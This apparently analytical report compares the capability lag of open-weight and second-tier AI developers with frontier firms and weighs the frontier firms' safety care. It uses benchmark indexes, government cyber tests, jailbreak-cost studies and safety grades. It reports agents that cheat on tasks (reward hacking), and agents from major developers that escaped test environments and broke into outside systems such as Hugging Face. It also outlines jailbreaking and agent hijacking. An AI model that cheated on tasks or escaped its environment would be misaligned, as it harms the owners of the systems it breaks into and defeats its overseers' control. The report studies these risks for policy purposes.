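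As scaling01 explains, each benchmark gets two numbers. Its difficulty, D, is the capability a model needs to score 50%. Its slope, α, describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model gets a capability, C. In the usual form of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. As an invented example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and a model with a capability of 158 should score 69%. If the slope were 0.3, the second model would score 92%, so the steeper benchmark would separate the two models more clearly. The method doesn't require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks, so it can compare a new model with one from years ago.

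In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it reported an average gap of four months, or 8 points, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That comparison looks odd at first, because GPT-5.5 came eight and a half months after GPT-5. Part of the explanation is probably that progress comes in steps. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, its Epoch AI score of 151.6 fell between those of its nearest neighbours on the frontier, GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Its lag was five months counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counted from GPT-5. Three days after its release, it was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

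A tiny difference in score can therefore change the estimated lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just under GPT-5's 150.00, so Raschka's rule would put it eight months behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, GPT-5 would no longer count as a match, and the lag could fall to under five months, the gap to Gemini 3 Pro. A tenth of a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.1, which has an interval of 147.6 to 157.1.

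The scores also change when Epoch AI refits the model with new data. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, while GPT-5's top score was 150 in both. A three-point shift is large compared with a gap of seven or eight points, so the change from three months to four is weak evidence that laggards fell further behind.

A single score also hides a developer's strengths and weaknesses. In July, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for graphics chips but trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Kimi K3's ECI score of about 155.5 falls between those two levels. For someone worried about a particular harm, a test of the relevant skill is more useful than an overall score.

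### Tests of hacking skill

The most careful measurements of a dangerous skill are in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to attack computers since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

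For the second part, AISI built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber skill when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this network, a longer lag than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months for open-weight models.

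AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so a good result there doesn't prove that a model could attack a well-protected company.

AISI had found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months from January to September 2025, so the gap in cyber skill seems to have narrowed. But AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would soon match the leaders' most recent advances. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the two open-weight models had matched only models from before those jumps.

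The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and got a similar cyber result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber, about four months behind, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, about six months behind. Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points better would solve ten out of eleven.

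A four-month gap can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. In one of CAISI's tests, models built attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters switched off. Attackers with ordinary accounts get the filtered versions, so the difference may be smaller for them in practice.

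The October figure of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 comes from a version of the ECI that Epoch AI builds only from cyber tests. That figure doesn't fit well with a steadily narrowing gap, though Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Neither AISI nor CAISI measured how far behind these models are in helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Why one model can have several lags

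How far GLM-5.2 lags behind the leading models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches it to GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and estimates a lag of 3.4 months. The lag is about four months on the government institutes' cyber scores, about six on CAISI's overall score, and almost seven on AISI's simulated network. If danger doubled every four months, a laggard would have to be 1.8 times as careless as the leader to pose the same risk at the shortest of these lags, and 3.4 times as careless at the longest.

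| Source and date | Laggard | Test | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, average | ECI | 3 |
| AISI, 2025 | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, average | ECI | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 |
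| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
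| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6, to pass Opus 4.5 | Office and coding tasks for agents | 4.8 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | GLM-5.2, to pass GPT-5.2 | Office and coding tasks for agents | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | ECI, cyber tests only | 6–7 |
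| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 5.8 |

The shortest lags come from the Artificial Analysis indexes. scaling01 notes that, in July, short coding problems and work by agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Developers everywhere work hard on these useful skills, and Moonshot is good at them. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The longer lags come from tests of hacking a whole network and working out how to assemble furniture, which a developer seeking a high public score probably wouldn't practise.

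People also disagree about whether the gap is closing, again partly because of the tests they use. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for the newer models. Raschka's series has no clear trend. In it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

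Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three periods instead of fitting a single trend line to all the years, which they think is a mistake. Each period begins when a leader finds a new way to make models useful, and each has its own tests. The leader jumps ahead at the start of a period, and then the others work out what it did. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, the model that began the current period.

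Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period. But three periods give only two ratios, and the second depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight developers took six months to match it, which is more than half of the previous period's 8.5 months. The idea of cycles seems sounder than the idea of halving. If the gap does move in cycles, a small gap measured late in one could be a poor guide to the gap after the next breakthrough.

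### When developers can't see the questions

A model's score on a public test can rise without the model getting much better in general. The answers may end up in the training data by accident, or the developer may train the model on tasks that closely resemble the test. If this happens more with laggards' models than with leaders', public tests make the gap look smaller than it is.

CAISI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 provide some evidence that public benchmarks can understate the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests demand different skills, so PortBench's secrecy may not fully explain why the gap is wider there. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus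 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but this is hard to reconcile with its PortBench score, which was well below even that of the older Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis has been moving its Intelligence Index towards private tests for the same reason. In September, it gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It reports that tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index by the next version. Version 5, from 27 October, raised the share to 60%. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

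Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points. But on 27 October Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The best models people could download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each, according to the Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best downloadable models was therefore 26 points until Moonshot released Kimi's weights eight days later.

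Some of the increase from 3 to 12 may come from harder tests rather than from tuning for public ones. Harder tests can widen the score gaps between the top models even when no developer has tuned its models for them, and the new version added two tests, each worth 15% of the total. One is FrontierCode 2.0, a private test in which models change real software projects and graders judge whether each project's maintainer would accept the change. The other is a set of scientific tasks that Artificial Analysis doesn't count as private.

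Some laggards did comparatively well on the private coding test, FrontierCode 2.0. 杨 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was just behind Argon. DeepSeek's overall index score of 32 was still far below Argon's 50, so its weakness lay in other parts of the index.

No fixed rule converts points on this index into months, because Artificial Analysis calculates it as a weighted average of nine quite different scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind at the end of October and, by Raschka's count, 64 days behind a week later. Both figures can be right if the leaders improved a lot in two months, or if the Progress Index measures different skills.

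Private tests may not be equally private for all developers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, but it had to send its questions to cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Closed developers may therefore have a chance to see questions that open-weight developers never see, though this isn't evidence that any of them has used it.

### Hidden models, large models and cheap models

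Developers can have a capability months before they release it to the public, so the measured gap depends on which date is used. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI as Mythos Preview, on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored Fable 5 on the Progress Index, reached the same level of capability when its weights were released on 4 November, the delay is 4.9 months from Fable 5's public release, 6.9 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or 8.3 months from its first use inside Anthropic.

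Whether to measure the lag from a model's first internal use or from its public release depends on the risk. Public release is the relevant date for misuse, because a criminal can't use a model that stays inside Anthropic. An accident inside the laboratory could happen from the first day of internal use. Some models are released only to selected customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. A lag based on generally available models leaves it out.

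Delays between training and release don't necessarily mean that the true gap has grown. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it in 2023, compared with the 114 days they estimate between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Laggards also have unreleased models. But scaling01 thinks that American firms test for safety more thoroughly before release, and that this could add about a month to the real gap.

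A model's size affects how much good or harm its owner can do with it. A developer with a large, inefficient model and fewer chips can run fewer copies, so two developers whose models score equally may differ a good deal in what they can do at scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice scaling01's estimate for Opus 4.8, and according to scaling01 it also needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. Mythos is rumoured to be far larger, with 10 trillion parameters, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

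The open models are cheaper to run, however. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could both solve every time, AISI calculated that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. On a separate set of tasks shared by Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the costs were $15.17 and $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 44 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker can make up for some of DeepSeek's failures on harder tasks by trying again.

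In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card, which need no data centre, trailed the frontier by a year or less. This lag is longer than any in the table, but people can run these models at home without anyone else knowing.

### A forecast and what happened next

In July 2026 scaling01 used the ECI to predict when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic hadn't published a score on Epoch AI's scale, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161. On its current trend, Moonshot would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February. Z.ai would reach it on 31 December. A trend through the best models from any Chinese developer was slower and would reach 161 in March 2027.

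The 8.6 months start from the announcement on 7 April, more than three months before scaling01 made the forecast. From mid-July, Moonshot's expected wait was about five months.

An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would test the forecast properly, but Raschka's Progress Index allows a rough check. The first closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index was Fable 5.1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5. scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, one point below Mythos Preview. If the two are that close, Moonshot reached the level of Mythos Preview by 4 November, three days before the forecast interval began and seven weeks before its central date.

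That probably makes the forecast look worse than it was, since the Artificial Analysis indexes place Moonshot closer to the leaders than the ECI does. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on the Progress Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. If the same difference of one to two months applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI between mid-December and early January, about when scaling01 expected. scaling01 also suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model made from Mythos Preview, which would make Fable 5 a little easier to match. The forecast was therefore either about right or somewhat too slow.

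None of this shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack as well as Mythos Preview. Moonshot's general scores have been much better documented than its record on dangerous skills, and in October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber tests was GLM-5.3 rather than a Kimi model.

### Open, Chinese and second-tier closed developers

Lags differ widely even among open-weight developers. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and America's Ergo both have open weights, but by Raschka's count Kimi was about three months ahead.

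Chinese developers that keep their weights private aren't necessarily closer to the frontier. Alibaba released a preview of the closed Qwen 3.6 Max on 20 April 2026, the same day that Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scores the Alibaba model at 150.2 and the Moonshot model at 151.6. Both scores fall between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the two models were between 5.0 and 8.4 months behind the frontier.

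Few people have directly measured how far closed American developers below the top lag behind the leaders, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 points when it came out on 8 April 2026, between GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Meta was therefore 2.0 to 3.9 months behind, closer to the frontier than the open-weight developers were that month.

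By July an open-weight developer had overtaken two rich American firms that keep their best models closed, at least on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 points, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. Claude Fable 5 led with 60. A year earlier SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had been at the frontier. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the ECI, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3.

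Google has moved in the other direction, and faster. On 27 October its best model on the index was Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points, 8 behind the leader and only 4 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS reports that Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November and took first place, until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65. A list of frontier developers based on the October scores might have left out Google a few weeks before it took the lead.

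## How careful the developers at the frontier are

If only frontier developers matter, the risk in December 2026 depends on the least careful of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That is somewhat reassuring if all three are careful, but much less so if one is nearly as careless as the laggards. Few testers have compared these firms under the same conditions, and most of those who have measured only the firms' safeguards against people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks.

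### What it costs to get past the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same jailbreaks on the best models of four developers in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five areas: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They used 1,500 jailbreaks built from mostly public techniques. 1,000 combined the techniques at random, and an experienced tester made the other 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal, meaning that an attacker could reuse it, if it produced usable help with at least three quarters of the requests in one area.

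| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

These results are from July. SpaceXAI has since fallen well behind, so of the three firms now at the frontier, Google did worst.

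According to the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, $58 buys a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one area. The report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of the model in every area. The expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology, where they had produced ten on the older Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse.

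FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately easier than it could have been. It left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and tries again. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at AISI, Davies reports that every system could eventually be jailbroken, though it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other harmful content. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore resist low-effort attacks, but a determined expert could probably still bypass their safeguards.

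Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Their automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found, so the true counts are probably higher. They tested only closed models, but used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests and open-weight models to rate them, because closed models often refused.

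### Turning dollars into months

If danger doubles every four months, each doubling of carelessness cancels out four months of lag. Suppose carelessness is inversely proportional to the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. SpaceXAI would then be about 240 times as careless as Anthropic or OpenAI (a cost ratio of 14,000/58), or roughly eight doublings. It would have to be 32 months behind them before it added less risk than either. Google would be 50 times as careless and would have to be 23 months behind. No published estimate of either firm's lag is close to that long, so under these assumptions the lag would hardly matter.

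But the cost of breaking a model is not proportional to the risk. Part of the ratio probably reflects prices, since the attacker's main expense is access to the model, and a developer can raise that by charging more. The counts of successful jailbreaks are a cleaner comparison. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random jailbreaks were universal. When none of 1,000 attempts works, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. Grok's rate is at least 21 times as high, enough to offset about 18 months of lag.

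Attackers' budgets matter even more. A gang planning a ransomware campaign can probably afford $14,000 as well as $58. Suppose that, of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 would spend $58 and 300 would spend $14,000. The weaker safeguards would then let through three times as many attackers, which cancels out only about six months of lag. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also post it online, and others can then use it for free until the developer blocks it. But the dollar figure leaves out the chance that hundreds of failed attempts will get an attacker's account closed or lead to a police visit.

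The chance that a single attempt succeeds is closer to what the risk calculation needs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by an AI security company, reports this figure for 54 models. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November. By this measure, Google's safeguards fail about four times as often as OpenAI's, which cancels out eight months of lag. The models and methods differ from FAR.AI's, so it's hard to tell how much of the change since July is real improvement.

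Even a fourfold difference shrinks if attackers keep trying. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, ten attempts would break Neon 44% of the time and Astra 13% of the time. Fifty attempts would break them 95% and 51% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

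### Grades for whole companies

Jailbreak tests cover a small part of what a careful developer does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of it. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including how the companies test for risks, how they govern themselves, and whether they have a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable systems (which the index calls "existential safety"). The best possible overall score is 4.3.

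| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
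| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three frontier developers rank highest, but their grades are mediocre. The reviewers called the industry's work on existential safety "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers.

The leaders' poor grades for existential safety strengthen the case for watching them, because a laggard can't be many times as careless as a leader that is already careless. Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong safeguards against misuse weaken that case.

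The index partly rewards openness. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and a firm that publishes little about its testing will probably lose marks on other indicators too, even if it tests a lot. The Future of Life Institute says that the Chinese firms without a published safety framework owe their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, so their grades are a poor guide to what the firms do themselves. The index also only covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

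### What Z.ai's model refuses

Two organisations tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and their results appear to conflict. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI, which included offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the frontier of risk is different from the frontier of capability.

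CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But each of those requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building working exploits, with no stated purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2 may be reacting to openly bad intentions and not to what the task itself could do, in which case an attacker could easily avoid refusals by leaving out the purpose.

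GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. It did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads while it works. None of 31 public attacks of this kind succeeded. Z.ai has clearly put some work into safeguards, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

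More refusals don't always mean less harm, because a model that refuses every task resembling an attack is of little use to people who need to understand one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos thinks that supporters of open models exaggerate how much these models help defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

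Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the firm would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then released the weights. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on their best cyber models are permanent. If defences halve the danger every six months, a two-week delay removes about 5% of it. Still, the delay shows that a laggard can become more careful.

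### Who is worst inside each line

Any rule that covers only the leaders needs a cutoff. The next table shows which developer has the worst published score as the cutoff widens to include more developers. Two of the columns come from Gray Swan's tests of agents. One is the rate of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task. The other is the rate at which attackers hijack an agent within 15 attempts. The figure for Moonshot is from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

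| Line drawn | Developers it adds | Cheapest to jailbreak | Lowest overall grade | Highest reported rate of cheating | Highest reported rate of hijacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the frontier | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Google, $278 | Google, C | Google, 62.8% | Anthropic, slightly above Google's 2.5% |
| Within about 3 months | Meta, Moonshot | Google, $278 | Meta, D+ | Google, 62.8% | Moonshot, 64.7% |
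| Within 6 months | Amazon | Google, $278 | Meta, D+ | Google, 62.8% | Moonshot, 64.7% |
| Within 12 months | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, $58 | DeepSeek, F | Google, 62.8% | Moonshot, 64.7% |

The placements are approximate. Moonshot was 3.1 months behind on 3 December, and Meta's latest model scores a little higher than Moonshot's. SpaceXAI is in the last row because Grok 4.7 scores about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Mistral, which has the lowest grade, is missing because its lag is too uncertain.

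Counting only the three leaders as the frontier improves the worst score on some measures but not all. The improvement is large for hijacking and moderate for the grades. The lowest cost of a jailbreak rises from $58 to $278, which would stop very few attackers. The highest reported rate of cheating stays the same, because it belongs to one of the three leaders.

That rate comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's less capable models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Google's models therefore scored near both ends of the same test, so a rule that assigns each firm a single level of care can badly misjudge it. Results also depend on a model's settings. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attackers who could adapt over several turns got past Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time, and that switching on the model's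 reasoning roughly halved that rate.

Moonshot and Amazon are in neither FAR.AI's test nor the index, although they are among the laggards closest to the frontier. A better-studied firm could easily look worse than they do only because it has been tested. One of the testers, Gray Swan (2026), also works with AI developers. It does private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed twelve of its public tests with Nvidia, but it pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the results. One of Nvidia's own models had the worst hijacking rate, at 94.3%, so the partnership doesn't seem to have secured Nvidia a good score.

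### When the leaders' own agents got out

Jailbreak tests measure how well a firm stops other people from misusing its models, but they are weak evidence of whether the firm itself can control those models. During 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached outside systems without permission, including in the break-in at Hugging Face. F5 (2026), a security company, described three agents that left the closed environments where their developers were testing them.

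OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the same month that its GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. Good safeguards against criminals didn't prevent an accident with the firm's own agents. The break-in supports the idea that more capable systems are more dangerous, since an agent has to be quite skilled to get out of a closed environment and into somebody else's computers. It also suggests that a firm with comparatively good ratings can be the first to cause a new kind of accident, because it is the first to have a system capable of causing it.

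The leaders have more known incidents than the laggards, but this doesn't show that they are more careless. They run more demanding tests, which give their agents more opportunities to misbehave, and they disclose more of what happens. Suppose a leader notices and reports 80% of its incidents and a laggard reports 10%. If the leader has reported four and the laggard one, the leader has probably had about five and the laggard about ten. The grades for information sharing fit this explanation, since the three leaders got a B- or better and no other developer got above a D+.

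A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per task, with every firm looking equally hard for them. Nobody has those figures across firms, but OpenAI has published something similar for its own models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has also added monitoring whenever customers let Astra use tools. Both are encouraging, though OpenAI is assessing its own models. The improvement would disappear if Astra did twice as many tasks or if each failure could do twice as much damage.

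### Do care and capability go together?

If the most capable developers were reliably the most careful, the frontier would be the best place for dangerous systems, and the claim that only frontier developers matter would be fairly reassuring. The safety index offers some evidence that the most capable developers are more careful. The three frontier companies among the nine it graded took the top three places. If grades were unrelated to capability, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. But the experts knew whose work they were grading, and the index favours firms that publish a lot.

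Tests of the models themselves give much weaker support. Davies found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the progress in resistance to engineering, which in some models raised the time needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The Grok results are consistent with this, since random attacks found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. In Cisco's tests, Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite best resisted attacks over several turns, failing about 8% of the time. Anthropic's models failed 11% to 16% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 73%. Nova did comparatively badly when attackers had only one turn, so the ranking depends on the type of attack.

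Developers with more capable systems aren't automatically more careful. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of Anthropic and OpenAI to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, such as filters on requests and answers. These methods are public, so a laggard could adopt them without first catching up in capability, at least on servers it controls. A leader could also neglect them. Money isn't enough either, since Google is as rich as any of its rivals and still did badly in July.

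Rankings can also change with one release. F5 put Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its security ranking in August. Its successor, Grok 4.7, later reached third place in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of several Claude models, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max came sixth. A regulator who singled out SpaceXAI in August for poor jailbreak resistance might have had to reconsider within months. However, F5 sells security products, and its ranking covers only common attacks. Grok 4.7 is hardly a safe model in general, since Gray Swan found that it cheated in 50.9% of runs.

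With only three firms at the frontier, the lowest standard of care among them can drop when another firm joins. SpaceXAI was still at the frontier in July 2025. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If it caught up again without changing its safety practices, the lowest grade at the frontier would fall from a C to an F, even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were as careful as before.

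## How laggards catch up through ideas, people, chips and released weights

A laggard's carelessness matters more as it catches up, and the main obstacle to catching up is a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), combined. OpenAI spent even more. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Despite this gap, the laggards are only months behind.

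### What ten times the compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this equation:

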